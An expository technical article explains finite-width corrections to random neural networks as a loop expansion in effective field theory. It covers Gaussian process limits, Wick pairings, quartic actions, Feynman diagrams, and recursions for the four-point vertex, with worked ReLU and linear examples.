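# Finite-width corrections to neural networks as a loop expansion in effective field theory

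## What does a random neural network compute when its layers are infinitely wide?

A neural network is a function built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network fits a set of examples. In practice, these start at random values, so the statistics of random networks describe networks before training. The statistics become simpler as the layers get wider, and a random network with infinitely many neurons in each layer computes a Gaussian random function. Real networks have finite width, and finite-width corrections are the terms, ordered by powers of one over the width, that account for the difference.

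A field theory without interactions is Gaussian and exactly solvable. Physicists have long used a series of diagrams, made of lines, vertices and loops, to calculate the small deviations from the Gaussian that weak interactions cause. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a monograph that grew out of research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, applies this method to deep networks, starting from the Gaussian limit.

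### The network and its ensemble

The standard test case is the multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network, in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. An input x is a list of n₀ numbers, for instance the pixels of an image. The first layer turns it into preactivations, one for each neuron i:

z_i^(1)(x) = b_i^(1) + Σ_j W_ij^(1) x_j

Every later layer applies an activation function σ to the preactivations before it and repeats the operation:

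z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = b_i^(ℓ+1) + Σ_j W_ij^(ℓ+1) σ(z_j^(ℓ)(x))

The upper label numbers the layers from 1 to the depth L. All layers but the last are hidden, and for simplicity they have the same width n, so the sum over j in the second formula has n terms. The preactivations of the last layer are the network's output. Common choices for σ are the ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, which is smooth.

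Before training, the weights and biases are independent Gaussian random variables with mean zero. The biases have variance C_b, and the weights have variance C_W/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron (n₀ in the first layer). A preactivation sums n random terms, so dividing by n keeps its variance of order one however wide the layer is. The ensemble is the set of all networks that can be drawn this way, weighted by their probability, and E[…] denotes an average over it.

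Once the weights and biases are drawn, the network computes a fixed function of x, but which function it computes depends on the random draw. Finding the distribution of that function directly would mean integrating over every weight and bias. Even a toy network that Roberts and Yaida illustrate, with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and a single output, has 91 of them.

### Why the preactivations become Gaussian

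The first layer needs no limit. For a fixed input, z_i^(1)(x) is a sum of Gaussian variables with fixed coefficients, and such a sum is exactly Gaussian at any width. Each neuron has its own weights and bias, so different neurons are independent. The covariance between the preactivations of one neuron at two inputs x and x′ is

K^(1)(x,x′) = C_b + C_W (x·x′)/n₀.

In the second layer, z_i^(2) is a sum of n terms W_ij σ(z_j^(1)), one for each first-layer neuron. These terms are independent and identically distributed, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, even though σ(z_j^(1)) is not Gaussian. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the same holds jointly for several inputs.

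That settles a single neuron. Two neurons of the second layer have separate weights, so they are uncorrelated, but both take their signals from the same first layer, and at finite n this makes them dependent. Neal, who first studied the limit, missed this point in his thesis. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, corrects the slip and builds a proof on the way round it. Hold the first layer fixed. The second-layer neurons are then independent, and with Gaussian weights they are exactly Gaussian, with a common covariance

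C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j(x)) σ(z_j(x′)).

This quantity varies between draws of the first layer, but it is an average over n neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its mean as n grows. In the limit, every draw gives the same covariance and the neurons become independent. At finite n some variation remains, and it causes the interactions in real networks. In deeper layers, the terms of the average are slightly dependent, and the hard part of Hanin's proof is showing that this dependence is weak enough for the law of large numbers to hold.

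The result is a rule that takes the kernel K of one layer to the kernel of the next:

K^(ℓ+1)(x,x′) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z) σ(z′)⟩

Here z and z′ are Gaussian variables with mean zero, K^(ℓ) gives their variances and covariance, and the angle brackets denote the average over them. For two inputs, the ensemble therefore reduces to three numbers per layer, the two variances and the covariance.

A ReLU network with a single input gives a simple example of the kernel map. The ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so ⟨σ(z)²⟩ = K/2 and the next kernel is C_b + C_W K/2. With no biases, the variance stays constant across layers if C_W = 2 and halves at each layer if C_W = 1.

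For two inputs the error function, a smooth step similar to tanh, gives a closed formula that Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, quote:

⟨σ(z) σ(z′)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin[ 2K(x,x′) / √((1 + 2K(x,x))(1 + 2K(x′,x′))) ]

Suppose C_W = 1, there are no biases, and the first layer has variance 1 for each of two inputs and covariance 0.5 between them. The second layer then has variance (2/π) arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465 and covariance (2/π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.216, and the third has variance 0.320 and covariance 0.144. Signals shrink from layer to layer, and the correlation between the two inputs falls from 0.50 to 0.47 to 0.45.

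An infinitely wide random network computes a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, which means that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance K^(L). Separate outputs of the network are independent draws. Ringel and colleagues call such a distribution over functions a free field theory, where the network function corresponds to the field and the input x to position in space.

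Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, established the Gaussian process limit for networks with one hidden layer, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived the covariance analytically for certain activation functions. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended the limit to deep networks by taking the widths to infinity one layer after another, while *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) let all the layers grow together. For Gaussian weights, the best rate that *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) cites for the distance to the Gaussian is the sum of 1/n over the hidden layers, where n is the width of each layer.

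Choosing Gaussian weights is mostly a convenience. Hanin assumes only that the weights have mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments, because by the central limit theorem the other details of their distribution don't affect the limit. A non-Gaussian bias, however, would affect the result at any width, because each neuron has only one bias and there is no averaging over it. The first layer is also an exception, since its sum runs over the n₀ components of the input, and n₀ stays fixed as the width grows.

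### Correlators and Wick's pairing rule

Measuring how far a distribution is from Gaussian requires quantities that vanish when it is exactly Gaussian. These are built from correlators, the ensemble averages of products of preactivations. The two-point correlator is E[z₁z₂] and the four-point correlator is E[z₁z₂z₃z₄], where each z is the preactivation of some neuron at some input. Correlators of an odd number of preactivations are zero because flipping the sign of all the weights and biases that feed a layer turns every z in that layer into −z, and the flipped network is exactly as probable as the original.

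For a Gaussian with mean zero the two-point correlators K₁₂ = E[z₁z₂] fix all the others. The rule is Wick's theorem: pair up the variables in every possible way, write a factor K for each pair, and add the results. Four variables allow three pairings, so

E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] = K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃.

There are 15 ways to pair six variables and 105 ways to pair eight. If all the variables are the same z with variance K, the rule gives E[z²] = K, E[z⁴] = 3K², E[z⁶] = 15K³ and E[z⁸] = 105K⁴.

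Roberts and Yaida derive the rule from a generating function. For one variable, completing the square in the Gaussian integral gives E[exp(Jz)] = exp(KJ²/2) for any number J. The coefficient of J^(2m) is E[z^(2m)]/(2m)! on the left side and K^m/(2^m m!) on the right, so E[z^(2m)] = K^m (2m)!/(2^m m!). The fraction (2m)!/(2^m m!) is the number of ways to pair 2m objects.

For two different neurons in an infinitely wide layer, the rule gives K² as the average of the product of their squares at the same input. Pairings that join one neuron to the other contribute nothing because the neurons' covariance is zero, so only one pairing remains. The result equals the product of the separate averages, as it must for independent neurons, and will serve later as a baseline.

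The connected four-point correlator is what remains of the four-point correlator after subtracting the three pairings:

E_c[z₁z₂z₃z₄] = E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₂]E[z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₃]E[z₂z₄] − E[z₁z₄]E[z₂z₃]

Statisticians call the four-point connected correlator the fourth cumulant. Connected correlators of six or more points are defined the same way, by subtracting all products of lower connected correlators, and for a Gaussian every one past two points is zero. Divided by the squared variance, the fourth cumulant of a single variable is the excess kurtosis, which is positive for tails fatter than the Gaussian's and negative for thinner ones. For example, a fair coin that returns +1 or −1 has no tails. It has E[z²] = 1 and E[z⁴] = 1, so its fourth cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2.

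### The action of a Gaussian is quadratic

Physicists prefer to describe a distribution p(z) by its action S(z), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density up to an additive constant. Equivalently p(z) = e^(−S(z))/Z, where the normalising factor Z is the integral of e^(−S). For a Gaussian of variance K the action is

S(z) = z²/(2K),

with no higher power of z. For several variables it is S = ½ Σ (K⁻¹)_ab z_a z_b, where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The converse holds as well: a quadratic action of this kind, provided that e^(−S) has a finite integral, always belongs to a Gaussian with mean zero.

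The two inputs from the example above, with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 in the first layer, give

S = (2/3)(z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₂²).

A change of variables removes the cross term z₁z₂, so the term is not a true interaction. With u = (z₁+z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁−z₂)/√2, the action becomes u²/3 + v². The density is then a function of u times a function of v, so u and v are independent. A suitable rotation turns any quadratic action into a sum of separate squares in this way, and a theory with such an action is called free.

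Roberts and Yaida point out, however, that no rotation can make the variables in a general quartic term independent, because a rotation of N variables has only about N² adjustable numbers, while the term has about N⁴ coefficients. They use the word "interaction" to mean this lack of independence.

### One variable with a quartic term

The smallest example of an interacting theory has a single variable and the action

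S(z) = z²/(2K) + (g/24) z⁴.

With only one variable there is no independence to break, but the quartic term still shifts the averages away from their Gaussian values, and the physicists' name for this is self-interaction. For g = 0 the variable is Gaussian with variance K. A positive g suppresses large values of z, which should lower the variance and thin the tails. The integrals are no longer elementary, so perturbation theory expands them in g. Let ⟨…⟩ be the average over the Gaussian with variance K. Up to a factor that cancels, every average in the full theory has the form

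E[f(z)] = ⟨f(z) e^(−gz⁴/24)⟩ / ⟨e^(−gz⁴/24)⟩,

and to first order in g one may replace the exponential by 1 − gz⁴/24. What remains are Gaussian averages of powers of z, which Wick's rule supplies.

The denominator is 1 − (g/24)·3K² = 1 − gK²/8. For the two-point value,

E[z²] = (K − (g/24)·15K³) / (1 − gK²/8) = K − (5/8)gK³ + (1/8)gK³ = K − gK³/2.

For the four-point value,

E[z⁴] = (3K² − (g/24)·105K⁴) / (1 − gK²/8) = 3K² − (35/8)gK⁴ + (3/8)gK⁴ = 3K² − 4gK⁴.

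Subtracting the three pairings, each equal to the square of the corrected two-point value, leaves the connected part:

E_c[z⁴] = 3K² − 4gK⁴ − 3(K − gK³/2)² = −gK⁴

Both signs agree with the expectation of a smaller variance and thinner tails. The coefficient g is the coupling of the theory. For the expansion to work, gK² must be small. The size of g alone is not enough to judge this, because g changes with the units of z. The variance is lower than in the free theory by a fraction gK²/2, and the excess kurtosis is −gK².

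Diagrams let us do this bookkeeping without the integrals. A line, called a propagator, represents a factor K from pairing two z's. A vertex represents a factor −g from one copy of the z⁴ term. Four line ends, called legs, meet at each vertex. Each z in the correlator is an outer end of the diagram.

The tree-level diagram for the connected four-point correlator is a cross, with lines joining four outer points to the four legs of one vertex. "Tree-level" means that the diagram has no closed loops. The outer points can be matched with the legs in 4·3·2·1 = 24 ways, which cancels the 24 in the action and is the reason for including it there. Each line contributes K and the vertex contributes −g, so the diagram's value is −gK⁴.

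The same vertex gives the shift in the two-point value. Two of its four legs connect to the outer points, and a line joins the other two to each other, so the diagram is a straight line with a loop attached at its middle. The first outer point can connect to any of four legs and the second to any of the remaining three, which leaves one way to close the loop. Dividing these 12 matchings by 24 gives a factor of 1/2. Each of the three lines contributes K and the vertex contributes −g, so the shift is −gK³/2.

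The remaining pairings account for the terms that cancelled. Of the 15 ways to pair up the two outer z's and the four at the vertex, three join the outer z's to each other and leave the vertex disconnected, with its four legs closed into two loops. The normalising denominator cancels these three. In the four-point case, 24 of the 105 pairings are crosses, 72 join one pair of outer points directly and connect the other pair through a vertex with a loop, and 9 have a disconnected vertex. The denominator cancels the 9, and the subtraction in the connected correlator cancels the 72.

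The first-order formulas become less accurate as g grows. With K = 1 and g = 0.01, they give a variance of 0.995 and a connected four-point value of −0.0100, while numerical integration of the exact distribution gives 0.9951 and −0.0097. With g = 0.1, they give 0.95 and −0.1, while the exact values are 0.956 and −0.074. The variance is still accurate to within one per cent, but the magnitude of the four-point value is too large by about a third.

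Most of the error comes from seven diagrams with two vertices, which total +(7/2)g²K⁶. In three of them, a pair of lines joins the two vertices, and the other four are crosses with a loop on one leg. Each diagram has one loop and a weight of one half. The first correction to the four-point value therefore has one loop at order g², while the first correction to the variance has one loop at order g, so the power of g alone doesn't determine the number of loops.

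The series also has a limitation that computing more terms does not remove. When g is negative, as fatter tails require, e^(−S) grows without bound at large z, so the action no longer defines a distribution. The first-order formulas still hold for a variable whose fourth cumulant is small and positive, but only as the beginning of an expansion whose action includes higher terms that keep the density finite.

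With many variables, the structure stays the same and the symbols gain indices. The coupling becomes a tensor g_abcd with one index per leg, the cross becomes −Σ g_abcd K₁ₐ K₂ᵦ K₃꜀ K₄ₔ, and the loop diagram for the two-point correlator becomes −½ Σ g_abcd K₁ₐ K₂ᵦ K_cd, where both sums run over a, b, c and d. The factor K_cd is the ring. Neither of its indices connects to an outer point, so the sum covers every variable that can appear in the ring, which in a network includes the neurons of a layer.

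### Effective field theory

An effective field theory keeps only the variables that matter at the scale of interest. Burgess's *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* presents such theories as tools for problems with a hierarchy of scales, such as low-energy processes in a theory that also contains very heavy particles. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) lists three ingredients for building one: the relevant variables, the symmetries that restrict their interactions, and a power counting, which ranks the possible terms by importance. In particle physics the ranking often uses E/Λ, the energy of the process divided by the energy above which the effective theory needs replacing. The heavy particles no longer appear explicitly, but they affect the values of the couplings. The full action has infinitely many terms, but only finitely many couplings contribute at any given order in E/Λ, so a physicist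 who stops at that order knows roughly how large the error is.

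## Where do the deviations from Gaussian behaviour come from at finite width?

Once the first layer is fixed, the second-layer neurons are exactly Gaussian, but at finite width their variance differs from network to network. In a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights, this variation is the only reason the output is not exactly Gaussian.

### A sum with fixed inputs and a sum with random ones

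The fourth moment shows what changes between the first layer and the second. Take a single input x and, for now, no biases. A first-layer preactivation is z = Σ_j W_j x_j, so z⁴ contains products of four weights, which Wick's rule pairs in three ways. Each pairing contributes (C_W/n₀)²(Σ_j x_j²)² = K², where K is the variance of z. The total is E[z⁴] = 3K², the Gaussian value, because the first layer is exactly Gaussian at any width.

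A second-layer preactivation is the same sum with σ(z_j) in place of x_j. The weights pair up in the same three ways, and each pairing now contributes G², where

G = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j)²

is the variance of a second-layer neuron once the first layer is fixed. (A bias adds C_b to G and changes nothing else.) The x_j were fixed numbers, but the σ(z_j) vary from network to network, so one more average remains, over the first layer:

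E[z⁴] = 3E[G²]

The same two steps give E[z²] = E[G]. Subtracting the three pairings leaves the connected correlator:

E_c[z⁴] = 3E[G²] − 3E[G]² = 3Var(G)

With Gaussian weights, a preactivation is Gaussian once the first layer is fixed, but its variance G depends on the draw of that layer. Draws with a large G tend to give outputs of large magnitude, while draws with a small G give outputs near zero. Pooling these Gaussians of unequal variance produces more extreme values, and more values near zero, than one Gaussian with the same overall variance. The fourth cumulant of the preactivation is proportional to the variance of G, so it would be zero if G were the same in every network. Since a variance is never negative, finite width can fatten the tails of the preactivation but never thin them.

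The relation between z and G extends to every order. For a fixed first layer, the generating function of the previous section is exp(GJ²/2), so over the whole ensemble

E[exp(Jz)] = E[exp(GJ²/2)].

The logarithm of the left side generates the connected correlators of z, and that of the right side generates the cumulants of G. Matching powers of J shows that the connected 2m-point correlator of z is the m-th cumulant of G times (2m)!/(2^m m!), the number of ways to pair 2m objects (3 for four points and 15 for six).

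G is an average of n independent terms, and the m-th cumulant of such an average shrinks as 1/n^(m−1). The connected four-point correlator is therefore of order 1/n, the six-point one of order 1/n² and the eight-point one of order 1/n³. In deeper layers the terms are no longer independent, but Hanin (2023) proves in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* that the same ordering holds there, under mild conditions on the activation function. A calculation to order 1/n can therefore ignore connected correlators beyond the four-point one.

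The second-layer variance E[G] equals the infinite-width kernel K^(2) at any width n, because the first layer is exactly Gaussian. From the third layer on, finite width can change the variance, although Hanin shows that for ReLU networks with C_W = 2 and no biases, the variance at a single input equals its infinite-width value at every depth and width.

### One hidden layer of ReLU neurons

The first-layer neurons are independent, so Var(G) is the variance of a single term C_W σ(z)² divided by n:

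Var(G) = V/n, with V = C_W² (⟨σ(z)⁴⟩ − ⟨σ(z)²⟩²)

In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, Yaida (2019) calls V the four-point vertex, a term from field theory. V does not depend on the width, so the width enters only through the factor 1/n.

Now let σ be the ReLU, with C_W = 2 and C_b = 0. The ReLU halves the even moments of the Gaussian, so ⟨σ²⟩ = K/2, as before, and ⟨σ⁴⟩ = 3K²/2. Then

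V = 4 (3K²/2 − K²/4) = 5K²,

and since E[G] = K,

E[z⁴] = 3K² (1 + 5/n).

This formula is exact. At n = 1, for example, the second-layer preactivation is the product of one weight, with variance 2, and one activation. Their fourth moments are 12 and 3K²/2, and the product of these moments, 18K², matches the formula.

A linear network, with σ(z) = z and C_W = 1, has ⟨σ²⟩ = K and ⟨σ⁴⟩ = 3K². This gives V = 2K² and E[z⁴] = 3K²(1 + 2/n). Roberts and Yaida also find the factor 1 + 2/n for each hidden layer of a deep linear network.

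The increase from 2 to 5 has two causes. About half of the ReLU neurons output zero for any given input, so G averages over half as many terms, which doubles the 2 to 4. The number of active neurons also varies from one draw to the next, which adds the remaining 1.

| Width n | ReLU: spread of G | ReLU: E[z⁴]/K² | Linear: spread of G | Linear: E[z⁴]/K² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3.75 | 32% | 3.30 |
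| 100 | 22% | 3.15 | 14% | 3.06 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 3.015 | 4% | 3.006 |

The spread of G, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean, falls only as 1/√n, while the excess in the fourth moment falls as 1/n. At width 1,000 the ensemble's fourth moment is within half a per cent of the Gaussian value, but the variance in a single ReLU network still typically differs from its mean by about 7 per cent.

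The coefficient of 1/n depends on the activation function. With no biases it is ⟨σ⁴⟩/⟨σ²⟩² − 1, which measures how unevenly the neurons contribute. For σ(z) = z², a few neurons dominate the average, and Yaida's general formula for powers of z gives 32/3, or about 10.7. If σ returns only +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so G is the same in every network and the second-layer preactivation is exactly Gaussian at a single input, even at n = 1. For tanh, the coefficient is close to 2 at small K, where the function is nearly linear, and falls towards zero at very large K, where it saturates.

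### The shape of the distribution

Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, describes the output of a wide network with one hidden layer as a Gaussian perturbed by the fourth Hermite polynomial, u⁴ − 6u² + 3, with a strength inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. The random variance G explains why. The density of z is the average over G of a Gaussian density with variance G. Expand that density around the mean variance, which is K in the two examples above. The term linear in G − K averages to zero, and the quadratic term is proportional to Var(G). In units of the standard deviation, u = z/√K, the result is

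p(u) ≈ φ(u) [1 + (V/(8nK²)) (u⁴ − 6u² + 3)],

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Antognini's result covers weights from any symmetric distribution, but if the weights are not Gaussian, their own fourth cumulant also contributes to the coefficient.

For the ReLU network, the coefficient is 5/(8n). The polynomial is positive for |u| below 0.74 and above 2.33, and negative in between, so probability moves from the shoulders of the bell curve to its centre and tails. At n = 100, the density at the centre rises by about 2 per cent, and the chance of an output more than three standard deviations from zero rises from 0.27 to about 0.37 per cent.

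The formula is unreliable far out in the tails because the polynomial grows without limit. The correction becomes as large as the Gaussian itself at about four standard deviations for n = 100 and about three for n = 20.

The expansion is not useful at very small widths, but the exact distribution can sometimes be calculated. In a linear network with two hidden neurons, G is K times the average of two squared standard Gaussians, so it follows an exponential distribution. Averaging over G gives the output a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−√2|z|/√K) and has a sharp peak at zero. Its fourth moment is 6K², which matches the formula 3K²(1 + 2/n) at n = 2.

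### Two neurons that share a covariance

So far z has been a single neuron. Let z₁ and z₂ be the preactivations of two neurons in the second layer, at the same input. The previous section noted that such neurons are uncorrelated but dependent, because they share a first layer. The variance G, which is the same for both, shows how strong the dependence is. For a fixed first layer they are independent, so the average of z₁²z₂² is G², and over the ensemble

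E[z₁²z₂²] = E[G²] = E[G]² + Var(G).

At infinite width, E[z₁²z₂²] equals E[G]². At finite width it is larger by Var(G) = V/n, which is the connected four-point correlator for two different neurons and one third of the value for a single neuron. If z₁ is large in a given network, G is probably large there too, so z₂ is more likely to be large, with either sign.

For a pair of neurons the effect is weak. In the ReLU example the correlation between z₁² and z₂² is 5/(2n + 15), which is 0.09 at n = 20, 0.023 at n = 100 and 0.0025 at n = 1,000. But every pair in the layer has it, and a layer of m neurons has about m²/2 pairs. Following a calculation that Roberts and Yaida do for linear networks, consider the average of z² over the m neurons of the second layer. Its variance is

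2E[G²]/m + Var(G).

The noise of the individual neurons, 2E[G²]/m, averages out as the second layer gets wider. Var(G) depends only on the width of the first layer, so averaging over the second layer doesn't reduce it. With 100 ReLU neurons in each layer, the two terms add up to 0.071K². Independent neurons with the same individual distributions would give 0.0215K², less than a third of that. The third layer takes the second layer's average as its input, so the fluctuations build up with depth, as a later section calculates.

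The shared variance also turns a free theory into an interacting one. Taking minus the logarithm of the averaged density gives Roberts and Yaida's action for the layer. At a single input, with K now the variance of the second layer, it is

S = Σ_i z_i²/(2K) − (V/(8nK⁴)) Σ_i Σ_j z_i² z_j²,

up to a correction of order 1/n to the quadratic term and further terms of order 1/n². The double sum is the square of Σ_i z_i². Rotating the neurons into one another leaves Σ_i z_i² unchanged, so no rotation can separate this term into independent pieces. Different neurons therefore interact, with a coupling of order 1/n.

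Because of the minus sign, e^(−S) grows without bound, as in the problematic case of the previous section. This happens only because the series is truncated. The true density is an average of Gaussian densities, so it does not have this problem.

### Which neurons and inputs the vertex connects

With several inputs, G becomes a matrix with an entry for each pair of inputs:

G(x,x′) = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j(x)) σ(z_j(x′))

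For a fixed first layer, two second-layer neurons i and j have covariance G(x,x′) if they are the same neuron and zero otherwise. Write this as δ_ij G(x,x′), where δ_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 when they differ. Wick's rule gives three pairings of four preactivations, each with two factors of G. Averaging over the first layer and subtracting the products of the means leaves

E_c[z_i(x₁) z_j(x₂) z_k(x₃) z_l(x₄)] = (1/n) [δ_ij δ_kl V_(12)(34) + δ_ik δ_jl V_(13)(24) + δ_il δ_jk V_(14)(23)],

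where V_(12)(34)/n is the covariance between G(x₁,x₂) and G(x₃,x₄). In terms of the activation function, with σ_a short for σ(z(x_a)),

V_(12)(34) = C_W² [⟨σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄⟩ − ⟨σ₁σ₂⟩⟨σ₃σ₄⟩].

The correlator is zero unless the neuron labels match in pairs. If all four labels are equal, all three terms contribute, which at a single input gives the 3V/n found above. If they form two different pairs, only one term contributes, giving V/n. Yaida shows that the same pattern of labels holds in every later layer, where only the values of V change.

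The order of the inputs matters. Swapping the two inputs inside a bracket, or swapping the brackets, leaves V unchanged, but moving an input from one bracket to the other generally does not. In a linear network with C_W = 1 and no biases,

V_(12)(34) = K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃.

In the earlier example, two inputs a and b each have variance 1 in the first layer, and their covariance there is 0.5. Then V_(aa)(bb) = 0.5, which measures how strongly a network's variance at a moves together with its variance at b. The fluctuations in the covariance between a and b have size V_(ab)(ab) = 1.25.

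If a and b are orthogonal, V_(aa)(bb) is zero but V_(ab)(ab) is still 1. The kernel between these inputs is zero, so G(a,b) averages to zero over the ensemble. In any one network, though, G(a,b) is typically about 1/√n away from zero, and every neuron in the layer has this same chance covariance, which vanishes at infinite width.

### The calculations of 2019

Several groups worked out corrections of this kind within a few months. Antognini's paper on networks with one hidden layer appeared in August 2019. In September, *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) estimated the average of the square of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) by summing over sets of four paths through the network. The NTK is the matrix of inner products of a network's parameter gradients, and it governs training by small gradient steps.

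Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, found a rule for the power of 1/n that bounds a correlator, including one that contains derivatives with respect to the weights. They proved it for linear networks, for ReLU networks with all inputs equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They conjectured that it holds in general, and it held in all their numerical tests. The rule does not give the coefficient, so it cannot distinguish the ReLU network's 5 from the linear network's 2. While they were finishing the paper, Huang and Yau published the Neural Tangent Hierarchy, a chain of equations for how the NTK changes during training, which Dyer and Gur-Ari note overlaps significantly with their own equations.

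Yaida's paper followed in October and supplied the coefficients for practically any activation function, any set of inputs and any fixed depth. Yaida computed the correlators of each layer from those of the layer before, to order 1/n, instead of treating the whole network at once. The method might fail only for activation functions that grow exponentially, because the Gaussian averages can then diverge. Roberts and Yaida later rederived the layer-by-layer equations from the action. Hanin, who credits Yaida with deriving the four-point equation first, gave a proof and extended the equations to six and eight points.

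Dyer and Gur-Ari had already applied their diagram method to the NTK. Their rule bounds the kernel's average change during training at order 1/n. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) used diagrams to compute first-order corrections to the statistics of the NTK. They evaluated these corrections for arbitrary inputs and found that the results agree with the statistics of sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

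## How are the corrections computed with diagrams?

In the second layer, the variance of G gives the finite-width correction directly, because the layer below is exactly Gaussian. From the third layer on, the layer below is slightly non-Gaussian, and the calculation has to carry this non-Gaussianity forward to the next layer. One standard approach is to write an action for a single layer and work out how its couplings change from one layer to the next. The other is to write one action for all the layers and compute the corrections from its diagrams. Both give the same correlators, but they differ in how they handle loops that run over all the neurons of a layer. At ordinary widths, these loops can make a naive single-layer calculation fail.

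Widths can differ between layers here, so n_ℓ denotes the width of layer ℓ. The fluctuations in layer ℓ come from the layer below, so the connected four-point correlator of layer ℓ is V/n_(ℓ−1). Most formulas below are for a single input, where K and V are plain numbers.

### An action for one layer

The quartic action found for the second layer keeps its form in every later layer, because the density of each layer is still an average of Gaussians. For m neurons at a single input it begins

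S(z) = Σ_i z_i²/(2k) − (v/8) Σ_i Σ_j z_i² z_j².

The number k is the variance that the neurons would have without the quartic term, and v is the quartic coupling.

The diagrams are those of the one-variable example, except that the four legs of the vertex now come in two pairs, and both legs of a pair belong to the same neuron. For the variance of neuron 1, one outer point can attach to any of the four legs. Suppose the other outer point attaches to the partner of that leg. The remaining pair then closes into a loop, and nothing ties the loop to neuron 1, so the sum over its label gives a factor m. These are 4 matchings. In the other 8, the second outer point attaches to a leg of the opposite pair, and every leg has to belong to neuron 1. With the factor v/8 and three lines worth k each, the result is

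E[z²] = k + (v/2)(m + 2)k³.

For two different neurons, the connected average of z₁²z₂² has 8 matchings and no loop, so it equals vk⁴. Setting this equal to V/n_(ℓ−1) gives v = V/(n_(ℓ−1)K⁴) at leading order, the same coefficient as in the expansion of the second layer's density.

The step to the next layer needs averages of the activations σ(z) over this slightly non-Gaussian distribution. Yaida reduces them to Gaussian averages. For a function f of one neuron, the rule is

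E[f(z)] = ⟨f(z)⟩ + (1/n_(ℓ−1)) ⟨f(z) [ (S/(2K²)) (z² − K) + (V/(8K⁴)) (z⁴ − 6Kz² + 3K²) ]⟩,

where S without an argument is the self-energy correction, meaning that the two-point correlator is K + S/n_(ℓ−1). The term with V is the Hermite polynomial that described the output density of a network with one hidden layer.

A similar rule for two neurons gives the covariance between σ(z_j)² and σ(z_k)². Expanding e^(−S) to first order produces (v/8) Σ_i Σ_j z_i² z_j². Only two terms of this double sum connect neuron j to neuron k, so the covariance is (v/4)⟨σ²(z² − K)⟩². Adding up the covariances over all pairs of neurons in layer ℓ gives the recursion

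V^(ℓ+1) = C_W² (⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²) + (n_ℓ/n_(ℓ−1)) (C_W²/4) (V^(ℓ)/K⁴) ⟨σ²(z² − K)⟩².

Yaida proves by induction that this works at every depth. The proof assumes that in layer ℓ the two-point correlator is K + S/n_(ℓ−1), the connected four-point correlator is of order 1/n, and the higher ones are of order 1/n² or smaller, then derives the same statements for layer ℓ+1. The first layer satisfies them trivially, since its S and V are zero. Yaida writes the action only for the output, while Roberts and Yaida reconstruct one in every layer.

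With several inputs, V and K acquire input labels. As before, σ_a is short for σ(z(x_a)):

V^(ℓ+1)_(12)(34) = C_W² [⟨σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄⟩ − ⟨σ₁σ₂⟩⟨σ₃σ₄⟩] + (n_ℓ/n_(ℓ−1)) (C_W²/4) Σ V^(ab)(cd) ⟨σ₁σ₂(z_a z_b − K_ab)⟩ ⟨σ₃σ₄(z_c z_d − K_cd)⟩

Upper labels on V mean that V has been multiplied by the inverse kernel matrix once for each of its four inputs, which replaces the division by K⁴. The labels a, b, c and d run only over these four inputs, so each entry of V needs Gaussian integrals over at most four variables, even if the dataset holds thousands of images.

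### Loops that count every neuron

The factor m in the formula for the variance causes trouble. Solving that formula for k gives

k = E[z²] − (m + 2)V/(2n_(ℓ−1)K).

The correction grows with m, so it can be large even when V/n_(ℓ−1) is small. If the action covers a whole hidden layer, m is as large as n_(ℓ−1) and the correction is of order n/n, which is no smaller than the leading term. For example, in the second layer of a ReLU network with K = 1, V = 5 and 100 neurons in the first layer, k is 0.925 for one neuron, 0.70 for ten, zero for 38 and −1.55 for 100. A variance cannot be negative, and the true distribution of the 100 neurons is well behaved, so the error comes from the first-order formula.

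Roberts and Yaida avoid the problem by marginalising, or integrating out, the neurons that a calculation does not involve. A correlator involves only a few neurons, and the joint distribution of those few has an action of the same form with a small m. Integrating out a neuron replaces its z² in the quartic term by its average, which adds to the quadratic term of the remaining neurons. So k depends on how many neurons the action keeps. To leading order v stays the same, and measurable quantities such as E[z²] do not change at all. Field theorists call a coupling that changes in this way a running coupling.

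The output layer usually needs no such step, because its size stays fixed while the hidden layers grow. Yaida relies on this, and notes that an output layer as wide as the hidden ones would require summing an infinite series of "bubble diagrams", which are chains of loops. Each additional vertex in a chain contributes a factor 1/n_(ℓ−1), and each additional loop contributes a factor n_ℓ. These factors cancel when the widths are equal, so longer chains are no smaller than short ones.

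Using the action of a whole layer therefore requires the layer to be much narrower than the one before it, n_ℓ ≪ n_(ℓ−1).

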